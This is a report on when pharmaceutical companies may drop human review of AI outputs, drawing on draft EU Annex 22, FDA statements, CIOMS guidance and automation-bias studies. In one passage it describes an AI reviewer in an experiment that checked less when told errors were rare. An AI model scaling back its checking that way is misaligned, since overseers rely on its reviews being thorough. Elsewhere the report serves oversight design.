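Both clauses apply when a model informs a human operator's decision and the manufacturer has tested the model less thoroughly than it otherwise would. Clause 3.3 requires the description of the intended use to state the operator's responsibility, and it requires the manufacturer to monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires the manufacturer to keep records of the operator's work, which may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output", depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had.

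Bhandari describes this as a trade in which the company may test the model less if it documents and monitors the reviewer as part of the process. In his experience the human side is harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. The company would need evidence that the night-shift reviewer rejects the same vials as the day-shift reviewer, and a signature on each output would not be enough.

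No clause explicitly allows a fully tested model to run without a reviewer, but the wording gives fair support to that reading. Clause 3.1 refers to tasks that a model is meant to "assist or automate", and clause 4.3 to a process that the model replaces. The duties towards an operator apply only where there is an operator and testing has been reduced. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the page that presented the drafts, also mentions "procedures for human review when necessary", which implies that review is sometimes unnecessary. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues more generally that existing rules do not prohibit AI in manufacturing just because they don't mention it.

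The table separates what the draft states from what a manufacturer has to infer.

| Proposition | Basis in draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|
| The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces | Stated in 4.3 |
| The manufacturer must know how well that process performs | Stated in 4.3 as a consequence |
| If testing was reduced, the company must monitor the operator and keep records | Stated in 3.3 and 10.5 |
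| A model without a reviewer needs full testing | Inferred from 3.3 and 10.5 |
| A fully tested model may run without a reviewer | Inferred; no clause grants it |
| A person handles the undecided cases | Inferred from 9.2 |
| The company must write down why nobody reviews the outputs | Inferred from 3.1 and the general duty to manage risk |

Full testing requires the manufacturer to verify the test data's labels to a very high standard, for instance by having several experts label the same vials independently. It must also keep the test data away from the people who develop the model, using access controls and a log. If a small organisation can't separate its staff this way, anyone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The manufacturer must approve a test plan beforehand, then investigate and justify any departure from it, including any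 test data it left out. The draft discourages test data made by generative AI. The cost of meeting these requirements reduces what a company saves by removing its reviewer.

After the model goes into use, the company must also monitor its performance and check regularly that the incoming data still resemble the data the model was designed for.

Many companies will start with a person reviewing the model's outputs and later want to remove that review. Clause 10.1 covers this because it puts the whole process under change control and requires the company to evaluate whether any change to the process calls for a retest. Removing the reviewer changes the process even if the software stays the same, so a company that relies on its old test results must fully justify doing so.

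On what seems the natural reading, Clause 4.3 also becomes stricter in this situation, because the process being replaced is now the model and the reviewer together. Suppose the camera rejects 970 of 1,000 defective vials, and an inspector who looks at the accepted vials finds 10 of the remaining 30. Together they catch 98%, but the camera alone catches 97%, so it falls short even if it was much better than the inspectors who worked without it years ago. The company could improve the model or add a second one that looks for the defects the first tends to miss. The draft allows a model to consist of several models, so the company could argue that the two should be judged together.

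### What the industry objects to

ISPE (2025), an engineering association, objected in its consultation response to the exclusion of adaptive, probabilistic and generative models. It wants regulators to allow them in critical applications when a manufacturer has rigorously evaluated them and justified their use based on risk. It argues that a ban would hold back innovation and that the annex should instead set out expectations for these models.

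ISPE argues that suitable measures of model output already exist. One is the Brier score, which measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match what happens. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A model that gives a 90% chance of a defect scores 0.01 if the vial is defective and 0.81 if it is not. The Brier score works for a classifier that reports probabilities. ISPE's other suggestions for generative outputs, such as relevance and coherence, are weaker substitutes for a reviewer, because a batch summary can be relevant and coherent and still contain an invented test result.

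ISPE's complaint about the word "critical" is more convincing. The draft calls an application critical if its impact is "direct", but it does not define a direct impact. ISPE points out that international guidance on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree, and that related guidance sorts manufacturing models into three levels of impact. It fears that companies will treat too many uses as critical out of caution. Software that rates deviations is hard to classify because it never touches a product, but a low rating may mean that nobody investigates a contaminated batch. A graded scale would suit such software better than a yes-or-no test, although it would also make it easier for a company to place its own model one level too low.

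On clause 4.3, ISPE notes that AI may change a process so much that it can't be compared directly with the old one. For example, a model might predict a quality problem hours before any inspector could have seen it. ISPE proposes requiring the model to perform at least as well as the procedure or tests it replaces, where a comparison is possible. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open what evidence would replace the comparison where one isn't possible.

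ISPE also finds clause 10.5 too prescriptive. It prefers automated monitoring that alerts experts when results cross a preset limit, so that they review only what needs attention. ISPE slightly overstates the clause, which applies to models with reduced testing and states only that full review may be needed for them. Automated monitoring also detects only problems that affect the chosen measurements, and it would have had to compare sites to find the problem at Bhandari's client.

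ISPE also asks for less detail on how companies should keep test data independent. This is in tension with its wish to allow more kinds of model, because the case for leaving out a reviewer depends largely on tests that use this data.

IFPMA says the draft's exclusions are worded "very prescriptively and restrictively". This particularly concerns it because it regards EU annexes as regulation and thinks other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S. For models that keep learning, it suggests that a company and the regulator could agree in advance on performance criteria for future versions. A model could then change within those limits.

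In the same paper, IFPMA expects human oversight to erode as people get used to accepting a system's results, and thinks the problem may be worse with generative models because their output resembles human work. It also suspects that regulators hold digital systems to a higher standard than people because they are less familiar with the systems, and concludes that companies will have to measure human performance to set a fair standard. Both points help a company that wants to remove a reviewer, provided that it has measured human performance.

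### What EMA reconsidered in the summer of 2026

The comments had some effect. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the announcement of a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI and that EMA was still considering how to respond. Experts presented evidence in public on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second.

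Much of the discussion was to be about guardrails, which are automatic controls that restrict a model's inputs or block unacceptable outputs. A guardrail might stop a language model from entering a test result that does not exist in the laboratory's database. EMA asked how reliably guardrails catch invented data and wrong recommendations, and what must happen when they fail. It also asked how a company can show that its guardrails still work after the model changes.

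EMA asked how much human-in-the-loop oversight manufacturers still need once they have guardrails in place, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy and accountability. The first question implies that some oversight will remain, though perhaps less. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". A final annex could therefore allow generative models in some critical work and still bar them from specific decisions.

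EMA has not announced answers to these questions, though it expected the workshop to produce a report. Unless the draft changes, it gives companies no basis for leaving a language model's output unreviewed in a critical application. A justification for a static classifier is more secure, because EMA's questions are mostly about allowing other kinds of model. The details of the rules for static models could still change, since ISPE also wants "critical" defined and clauses 4.3 and 10.5 reworded.

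### Ten principles shared with the United States

EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly published ten guiding principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. The Polish legal news site Infor.pl lists them in *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, including human-centred design, a risk-based approach, a clear context of use, multidisciplinary expertise, and management of the system throughout its life. The site describes them as a general, non-binding framework. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* likewise presents them as principles that companies "can consider".

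*Регуляторы США и ЕС согласовали правила применения ИИ в разработке лекарств*, an article in the trade publication pharmapractice.ru, reports that under the principles, how much validation and oversight a system needs depends on its context and its possible effect on decisions. The article lists manufacturing among the stages the principles cover, while IFPMA notes that they do not address manufacturing specifically. The principles fit well with the idea that a low-risk, well-tested system needs less human review. However, they do not specify when a system may go without human review, and three months later the FDA took a position that seems to rule this out.

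### The warning letter to Purolea

On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic products, including some labelled for shingles and genital herpes. According to the letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), inspectors found insects and filth in the building in October 2025. The company had released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit, the staff responsible for approving or rejecting materials, procedures and finished drugs, had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

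The company had also used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. When inspectors pointed out that it had never validated its manufacturing process, which the law requires, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told it. The FDA held that the company should have reviewed the AI-written documents for accuracy and compliance, and that its failure to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c). This US manufacturing rule makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

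So far the letter applies an old rule to documents written with AI. A procedure that the quality unit has not properly approved would violate the same provision if a consultant or an intern had written it.

The FDA adds that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI to help with manufacturing compliance, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised person from its quality unit. The FDA bases this on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug is adulterated if its manufacture does not conform to good practice.

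Michael Davis, then acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later repeated the sentence without limiting it to Purolea. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), citing a report in the trade publication Inside Health Policy, quotes him as saying that an expert from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any output or recommendation from an AI agent "before it can be acted upon". He added that the FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a violation. *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported in September that Davis had become the centre's permanent director.

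### Whether "any output" includes a validated classifier

Read literally, the FDA's sentence would require a member of the quality unit to clear every vial that the camera accepts. On a line that fills 300 vials a minute, that would mean five decisions a second. Checking each vial properly would mean inspecting it by hand, which would make the camera pointless. Yet the manufacturer could keep using an older camera with hand-coded rules without this review, even if it missed more cracks, because that camera does not use AI. The FDA is unlikely to have intended this.

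The letter can also be read more narrowly. It is addressed to one company and covers what that company must do if it starts again. Its examples of AI use are the "development of procedures and specifications", and the violation it cites concerns documents. It refers to an "AI agent", a term that fits the assistant Purolea consulted better than a trained model inside equipment. Nothing in the letter suggests that Purolea had tested its AI for any purpose, so the FDA did not have to consider what validation might change. The law firm Dechert attributes the quality failures in the letter to reliance on AI-generated documentation. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not take the letter to mean that the agency is against AI.

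Existing US rules are similar. Under 21 CFR 211.68, manufacturers may use automatic equipment, including computers, if they check it regularly under a written programme. But when such equipment performs a significant step, the batch record must identify the person who checked that step (21 CFR 211.188). Checking that the camera passed its morning challenge test and rejected a normal number of vials is still very different from clearing each vial.

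The broader reading also has some support. The letter's sentence introduces procedures and specifications with "such as", so they are examples and the sentence is not limited to documents. Davis spoke of manufacturing activities as well as document creation, and required clearance before anyone acts on the output. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports a speech by an FDA official that could support either reading. She described AI as software and said manufacturers should validate it for its context of use, like other software, but stressed that people ultimately make the decisions.

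In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a post on ISPE's blog, Hubmayr takes the letter to confirm that a quality unit can't delegate its accountability to an algorithm. This is probably the most useful reading for a company with a validated classifier, because accountability doesn't depend on looking at every output. The quality unit could approve the camera's specification, validation report and confidence threshold, then review the camera's reject rates with the batch record before release. In that sense a person would have cleared the outputs, though as a batch. An inspector who read "any output" literally might not accept this, and the company would have no guidance to cite.

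The argument is much weaker for software that rates deviations, even if a company has validated it thoroughly. Deciding how serious a deviation is is the quality unit's job, and the software's rating is a recommendation in the ordinary sense. There are also far fewer deviations than vials, so a company can't claim that review is impossible. Under the European draft, a static model's ratings could in principle go unreviewed after full testing, but in the United States that would conflict with Davis's statement.

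Lawyers writing in the National Law Review ask how much review the FDA requires. They suggest a standard that would require less review as a tool's validated reliability rises, which would bring the US position close to the exchange in Annex 22. Without such a standard, they warn, quality staff who may have to answer for a violation have every reason to keep reviewing everything. They also raise the possibility of a voluntary programme in which the FDA would assess AI tools, so that manufacturers would not each have to validate the same product alone.

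The FDA may clarify the point, as RAPS reports that guidance on AI quality considerations in manufacturing is on its drug centre's agenda. Until that guidance appears, a company that supplies both markets would do well to keep a reviewer where review takes little effort, such as for a handful of deviations a day. It can then focus on justifying the lack of review for the vial camera, whose output no reviewer could keep up with.

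## Measuring what the human reviewer contributes

Even where the rules let a company drop a review, the company can't tell what it would lose until it knows how many errors its reviewers catch. In the earlier example, software sorts 10,000 safety reports a year and marks 20 serious ones as non-serious. If the specialist who checks the labels finds 18 of the 20, removing her raises the number of missed reports from two to 20. If she finds only four, removing her raises it from 16 to 20. The software is identical in both cases, so testing it would not reveal which one applies, and the company has to measure the review itself.

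The justification needs the reviewer detection rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that a human reviewer catches under working conditions. Approval records alone don't contain this rate. They show how often reviewers changed an output, but a reviewer who changes one label in a thousand may be checking very accurate software or may have stopped reading the labels. In *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control*, the consultant Ballerini (2026) suggests tracking both how often reviewers change outputs and the errors they detect.

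The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. This definition is based on results, so a company can test whether its oversight meets it.

### Planting errors in normal work

Waiting for real errors takes too long. Someone who rechecked 1,000 of the sorted reports would expect to find about two serious ones that the software had marked as non-serious, far too few to estimate a rate. The company can instead deliberately mislabel reports whose correct label it already knows and put them in the reviewers' normal queue.

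A coordinator outside the review team could choose serious reports from past years, update the dates and mark them as non-serious. Errors that the software made during testing are the best material, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The coordinator keeps a list of the planted reports and removes each one once the reviewer has decided, so that it never reaches the safety database. Reviewers can be told that the company plants errors, but they should not know which reports are planted or when.

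An announced test would probably overstate how well reviewers perform. The same problem arises with staff who check injectable medicines, because some regulatory inspectors expect companies to test these staff for fatigue at the end of a shift. Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025), in the ECA Foundation guide *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, doubt that an exam can detect fatigue, because people are nervous when their job may depend on the result, and the adrenaline counters their tiredness.

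Planting many errors at once causes a similar problem. If the company planted 60 in six weeks, they would make up about 5% of the reports in the queue, and the specialists would soon notice and read more carefully. If it spread them over a year, they would make up only 0.6%, which is still three times the real rate of such errors, but few people would notice.

There is some evidence that reviewers adjust their effort in this way, although it comes from an AI reviewer. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked drafts written by another AI, and it checked more when told that errors were common. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the drafts (27/600) contained an error. The experiment does not show how people behave,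 but a specialist with a full queue has a similar reason to skim when errors are rare.

The AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A detection rate therefore means little unless the company also records how much time reviewers had for each output.

The company also has to count false alarms, the correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. The software in the example labels 1,980 serious reports correctly. A specialist who downgrades ten of these by mistake cancels more than half the benefit of finding 18 wrong labels. If she found only four wrong labels, her review would add more errors than it removed.

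The results might look like this for 60 planted errors, half of them in reports that plainly mention a hospital stay or a death and half in reports where the reader has to infer that the event was serious:

| Type of report | Caught on quiet days | Caught on busy days | Detection rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness stated | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 90% (74–97%) |
| Seriousness inferred | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 50% (33–67%) |
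| All | 24 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 70% (57–80%) |

The overall rate of 70% would be misleading if most of the software's real errors were in reports of the second type. A simple word search could catch many errors of the first type anyway. Specialists may also miss more of the difficult errors on busy days, but with 15 reports in each group, the intervals of 42–85% and 15–58% overlap. The company would need to plant more errors before it blamed the workload.

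### The Knapp test

Makers of injectable medicines have an established way to measure how well human inspectors perform. EU rules on sterile products require automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection, according to *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*. The usual way to compare how well the two detect particles is the Knapp test, which Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980.

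La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes a test kit from a LEO Pharma site in France. In the kit, 10% of the units contained a particle, such as a fibre or a piece of glass or steel, and the rest were good. Posset and colleagues also say that the defective share is usually about 10%, because inspectors start to reject units too readily when a kit contains many defects. They recommend marking the defective units invisibly so that nobody can recognise them.

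Five inspectors each went through the LEO Pharma kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts on every unit. A unit's probability of detection is the share of its verdicts that were rejections. Units that people reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone", and the average probability of detection in this zone is the benchmark. The machine then inspects the same kit repeatedly and must at least match that average on the reject-zone units.

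Suppose the inspectors reject three defective vials 100%, 90% and 74% of the time, and a fourth 40% of the time. The fourth is outside the reject zone, so the benchmark is the average of the other three, 88%. A machine that rejects those three 95%, 92% and 80% of the time averages 89% and passes.

A smaller kit needs more runs. At a benchmark of 88%, reaching 95% confidence takes 12 runs with 80 units in the reject zone and 31 runs with 30 units, according to statistical tables that Knapp helped to develop. A manufacturer that lacks enough real defects can make its own, and *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set* describes a method for producing kits with any chosen defect at any chosen frequency.

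LEO Pharma also checked the stored images to confirm that the machine had rejected units because of the particle and not a harmless air bubble. A test of people who review AI outputs also needs to check their reasons for rejection, because a specialist who sends back a mislabelled report over a wrong date has not caught the mislabelling.

The Knapp benchmark does not measure a reviewer's detection rate. It leaves out the defects that people usually miss, so it can never fall below 70%, however poor the inspectors are. A machine can also pass while doing worse than people on the fourth vial. And inspectors in a Knapp test examine each vial without knowing the machine's result, whereas a reviewer usually sees the AI's answer first.

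### How people check AI output

Seeing a wrong answer first can do great harm. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
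|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a detection rate, because a radiologist who gave the correct rating had in effect overruled the AI. Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. However, the AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

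*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, once alone and once with AI advice. In 38 of the 560 assessments with advice, or 7%, they gave up a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25% because the AI contradicted it. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 7% can't be compared with the radiologists' figures, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right. Time pressure didn't change how often pathologists gave up a correct judgement, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The sample was too small to support more than a description of the data.

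*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment on identification tasks with AI advice, in which a similar measure was 9.0% for members of the US public and 3.9% for West Point cadets. The difference suggests that results from the general public may not carry over to trained staff. The experiment counted only cases in which people followed wrong advice, not omissions, such as when a specialist overlooks a serious report because the software raised no alarm.

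In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked supposed AI suggestions for emissions figures from tables in company reports. When participants had to supply the correct figure for any error they flagged, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked automation, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

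Many quality systems could easily end up with an approval screen on which approving takes one click but correcting requires a written reason. The reason is useful to an inspector, but the extra work of writing it may lower the number of corrections. Asking for a short reason in both cases would at least remove this difference in effort.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The survey attributes the bias to many participants having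 no incentive to review properly. However, bonuses made no difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, which fits poorly with that explanation, although a small bonus is hardly the same as responsibility for a patient. The mammogram study is also an exception, since radiologists were doing a task from their own work and still did badly.

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a mature system. Errors are rarer in real use than in the experiments, which should make them easier to miss, but reviewers at work have more training and more at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary by task, interface and accountability. A company therefore can't infer its own reviewers' detection rate from published rates, whether high or low. If its specialists catch 90% of planted errors in normal work, the radiologists' 45.5%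 is no reason to doubt that result.

### Errors that no single output shows

Planted errors test only what a reviewer can see in one output at a time. Such a test could easily miss the kind of failure that Bhandari described in a deviation tool in Pharmaceutical Online.

This tool, trained on data from a sterile plant, gave a packaging site only low and medium ratings, and the quality team approved them all. The ratings came with convincing files. The tool prompted the person who had raised each deviation with a few questions and drafted content for the corrective and preventive action, the plan for fixing the problem and preventing a recurrence.

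A medium rating for one packaging fault is unremarkable. Suppose that one deviation in ten is truly high-risk. Ten deviations in a row would then include no high-risk ones about 35% of the time, so even a reviewer who remembered ten ratings without a high one would have little reason to worry. With 60 in a row, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A reviewer who approves outputs one by one never sees this evidence because it builds up across many outputs.

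Bhandari concludes from the case that some errors are visible only across many files. That is probably right, but his account also leaves open the possibility that the approvers knew sterile production better than packaging. Some of the packaging deviations should have been rated high-risk, and a packaging expert might have noticed that from a single file. The company could test this by planting packaging deviations whose risk is rated too low in the queue. If packaging experts caught them and the usual approvers did not, the company would have a problem with its choice of reviewers as well as with its method.

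The distinction also applies to the sorting software. A specialist reading a single report can see that it was wrongly labelled as not serious if the patient spent a week in hospital. But she can't tell from that report that the software labels 12% of French reports as serious, compared with 20% of similar English ones, or that the share of serious labels has fallen since a supplier changed its form.

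The company has to test its periodic reviews separately. A coordinator could take a copy of last year's data, lower every high rating from one site to medium, and give the data to the people who normally look for trends. The test would show whether they find the change and how many months of data they need to find it. If they look only at company-wide totals, they may never find it.

Even a high detection rate on planted errors is no reason to drop the comparison between sites, because the two catch different errors.

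### Whether to repair a weak review or remove it

Suppose the company finds that its specialists catch only half of the errors that take some thought to spot. One manager may conclude that the review achieves little and can be dropped. Another may reply that patients depend on the specialists catching that half, and that the company should improve the review.

There is a serious case for removing the human reviewer. Others in the process may be less careful because they believe someone has checked the output, and the specialists who review it could spend that time on work where they make a difference. Adding a person to a capable system also doesn't always help. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74%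 for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians used the model as an aid and did not formally review its answers, so the trial is only indirect evidence about reviewers, but it does show how much of a model's advantage can be lost when people work with it.

However, a low detection rate by the reviewer does not show that the software is good. If the software misses 5% of serious reports and the reviewer catches a fifth of those, the process still misses 4%. That is already a poor result, and removing the reviewer raises the miss rate to 5%. The company needs separate evidence that the software is good enough, either alone or with other measures in place.

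Giving human reviewers better tools can also work well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court files in cases where a debtor had not responded to a claim. An AI assistant that cited the relevant passages cut their errors by 62% on the balance owed, 48% on the debtor's address and 47% on the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. It also made the checks 24% to 34% faster. A similar tool could show a drug-safety specialist the sentence in a report that bears most on whether the event was serious.

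The benefit probably depends on whether the tool makes the output easier to verify or just more convincing. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of AI outputs do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also notes that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. A reviewer can check a quotation from the patient's letter more easily than a paragraph generated to justify the software's label.

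Other fixes are simpler. Ballerini points out that reviewers need enough expertise to judge the output and the authority to override it, and that their judgement declines rapidly when they have too much to review. People who inspect vials by hand already work under limits for this reason. Posset and colleagues recommend 30 minutes of inspection, then a break of at least five minutes, for no more than four hours in total. A company could try similar limits for people who approve AI outputs all day.

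A company should try to improve its human review before measuring it, because it has some control over the result. A company that wants to remove its reviewers could overload them, measure a poor detection rate and present it as proof that they are useless. Under Annex 22's "no decrease" clause, the poor result would also lower the standard that the software has to meet. An inspector should therefore ask how many outputs each reviewer handled during the test and whether the company had tried to improve the review first. If the detection rate is still low after reasonable improvements, the case for removing the reviewers is much stronger.

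A company must repair a weak review where Article 22 of the GDPR applies and none of its exceptions does, because a person then has to take a meaningful part in the decision. In the United States, it must also repair a weak review of an AI agent's recommendations on quality matters if the FDA enforces the position that National Law Review reported. In that case, a low detection rate could itself become evidence that the company relies too much on its AI.

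## Carrying out the risk assessment

A reviewer's detection rate shows how many more errors would get through without her. A company uses a risk assessment to decide whether those extra errors are acceptable for patients. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A reviewer reduces the probability that a wrong output reaches a patient or a record, but does not affect how often the software is wrong or how ill a patient becomes when a warning comes late. Her review is therefore a risk control, like an alarm or a second test, and a company that removes it has to work out how much the risk rises.

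### What CIOMS requires

CIOMS states that a risk assessment should support the absence of a person in or on the loop "in any major or supporting PV process" (PV is pharmacovigilance). A company therefore can't skip the assessment just because its software only prepares work for others.

The requirement is good practice, not law. CIOMS is not a regulator, and it uses the words "as a rule" and "should". An inspector could still ask why a company departed from advice that regulators helped write.

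The rule also fails to cover processes in which a specialist opens a sample of reports every day, because someone is arguably on the loop even though most labels go unreviewed. This matters little in practice, because CIOMS expects a thorough risk analysis of every AI system that a company plans to use in drug safety.

A more serious problem is that the reasoning can become circular. According to CIOMS, the risk assessment determines how much human oversight a process needs, but it may also take existing oversight into account. A company could rate its software as low-risk because a specialist checks every label, and then cite that rating as a reason to stop the checks. To avoid this, the company has to assess the process as it will run without the specialist. It cannot rely on an older assessment that assumed human review, whether its own or the software supplier's.

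According to CIOMS, the assessment should consider the technology, the context of use, and the likelihood, detectability and impact of errors. It treats new substances, clinical trials and public health emergencies as high-risk contexts. The impact of errors varies widely in its examples. Software that searches a large database for duplicate reports will miss some, with little or no effect on patients. The late discovery of a serious side effect in a widely used medicine could be a disaster, even if it rarely happens.

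CIOMS also says a company must consider keeping a manual step, with a person fully in control of the final output, when the software alone can't match established human performance, when the reports are complex or ambiguous, or when the risks are unacceptably high.

### The steps of Q9

Most medicines companies already have a procedure for such assessments, based on the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023). ICH is an international council in which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, and the FDA has adopted the same text. Q9 covers the quality of medicines, so a drug-safety department applies it by analogy, but its steps do not depend on whether the product is a medicine or a report.

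The team begins by defining the risk question and its assumptions, gathering background data, appointing a leader and settling who will make the decision. "How many more serious reports would reach regulators late each year if nobody checked the labels, and what could happen to patients as a result?" is a better question than "Is the software safe?", which is too vague to answer. One assumption might be that the mix of products and languages stays the same.

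The risk assessment has three parts. In hazard identification, the team lists what might go wrong. The software could label a serious report as non-serious, or stop working over a weekend. A supplier could change its form so that the software no longer finds the field for hospital stays. In risk analysis, the team estimates how likely each hazard is and how severe its consequences would be. In risk evaluation, the team compares the results with criteria for what is acceptable and considers how strong the evidence is.

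The next step is risk control, in which the company reduces the risk, accepts it or does both. Q9 recommends checking whether a control creates new risks, and the company should check the same when it removes one. CIOMS expects automation to leave companies with fewer and less experienced drug-safety staff. If the software later begins to miss serious cases, the company may need people to read every report marked non-serious, but may no longer employ enough people who can. A company that relies on this fallback should therefore include the cost of keeping it.

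The company communicates the outcome to those who need it and reviews the assessment when new knowledge or events could change it. The higher the risk, the more often it should review the assessment.

Q9 also states that a company should not use a risk assessment to justify a practice that regulations or guidance would otherwise make unacceptable. If the FDA's drug centre treats acting on an AI agent's uncleared output as a violation, as National Law Review reported, a favourable assessment does not justify doing so at an American plant.

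### How formal the assessment has to be

The European Medicines Agency's guideline describes the formality of a risk assessment as a scale from low to high, and bases the level on three factors. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the hazards and the harm they could do. Importance is how much the decision matters for product quality, and complexity is how complicated the process is. An increase in any of these may call for a more formal assessment.

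Software that files incoming documents by date needs little formality in its risk assessment. Its owner could record the risk in an existing procedure, without a team or a separate report. A highly formal assessment would suit software that decides without human review which safety reports are serious, because few companies know their own detection rate, a mistake could delay a warning, and every later step depends on that decision. This assessment would involve a team from several departments, a facilitator who knows the method, a recognised risk tool and a report that covers every step.

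For the sorting software, that team would need at least a drug-safety physician, someone who understands the model, a statistician and someone from quality assurance. It should probably also include one of the current reviewers, who knows which reports are hard to judge.

Q9 rules out limited resources as a reason for a less formal risk assessment. A shortage of specialists is often why a company wants to automate. It may be a good reason to look for software, but it does not justify a two-page assessment.

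### The FDA's draft credibility framework

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) explains how a model's role in a decision affects the risk, which Q9 does not cover because it was not written for AI. The guidance sets out how a company can show that a model's output is credible, meaning that there is enough evidence to trust it for a particular use.

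The FDA published it as a draft in January 2025 and had not finalised it by summer 2026. The agency's page on AI in drug development still called it a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as "still pending finalization". Staff changes make the timing hard to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner who had promoted AI, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. She quoted Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as its contact at the drug centre, as saying it was unclear who leads the agency's AI work.

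The draft applies to AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These decisions include a company's own actions under FDA rules, and the FDA gives the processing of side-effect reports as an example. The draft excludes drug discovery and purely administrative uses that can't affect patients or the reliability of studies. Drug-safety departments would not normally submit their documentation but would have to show it to an inspector on request.

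The framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model helps to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and what other evidence the company will use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

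The third step, assessing model risk, matters most when there is no human reviewer. Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the model's output contributes to the answer relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how significant the harm from a wrong decision would be. A company has to rate the consequence without regard to how it uses the model, so it can't rate a missed death as less serious because someone checks the labels. Removing the reviewer can therefore raise only the influence rating.

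The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug in a clinical trial can cause a life-threatening reaction, and until now every participant has stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor proposes to let a model alone decide who is at low risk and can go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and the consequence of a wrong decision is high because a high-risk participant sent home could have the reaction there.

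In the second example, a model uses photographs to check whether every vial contains the right volume. The consequence is again high, since a wrong volume can lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so the FDA rates the influence as low and the model risk as medium.

The table extends the same reasoning to cases that the FDA does not discuss.

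| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone which trial participants go home | High | High | High | FDA |
| Checks fill volume; the plant also measures a sample | Low | High | Medium | FDA |
| Checks fill volume; no sample | High | High | High | Inferred |
| Labels safety reports; a specialist reads each report | Low to moderate | High | Medium or higher | Inferred |
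| Labels safety reports; nobody reads them first | High | High | High | Inferred |

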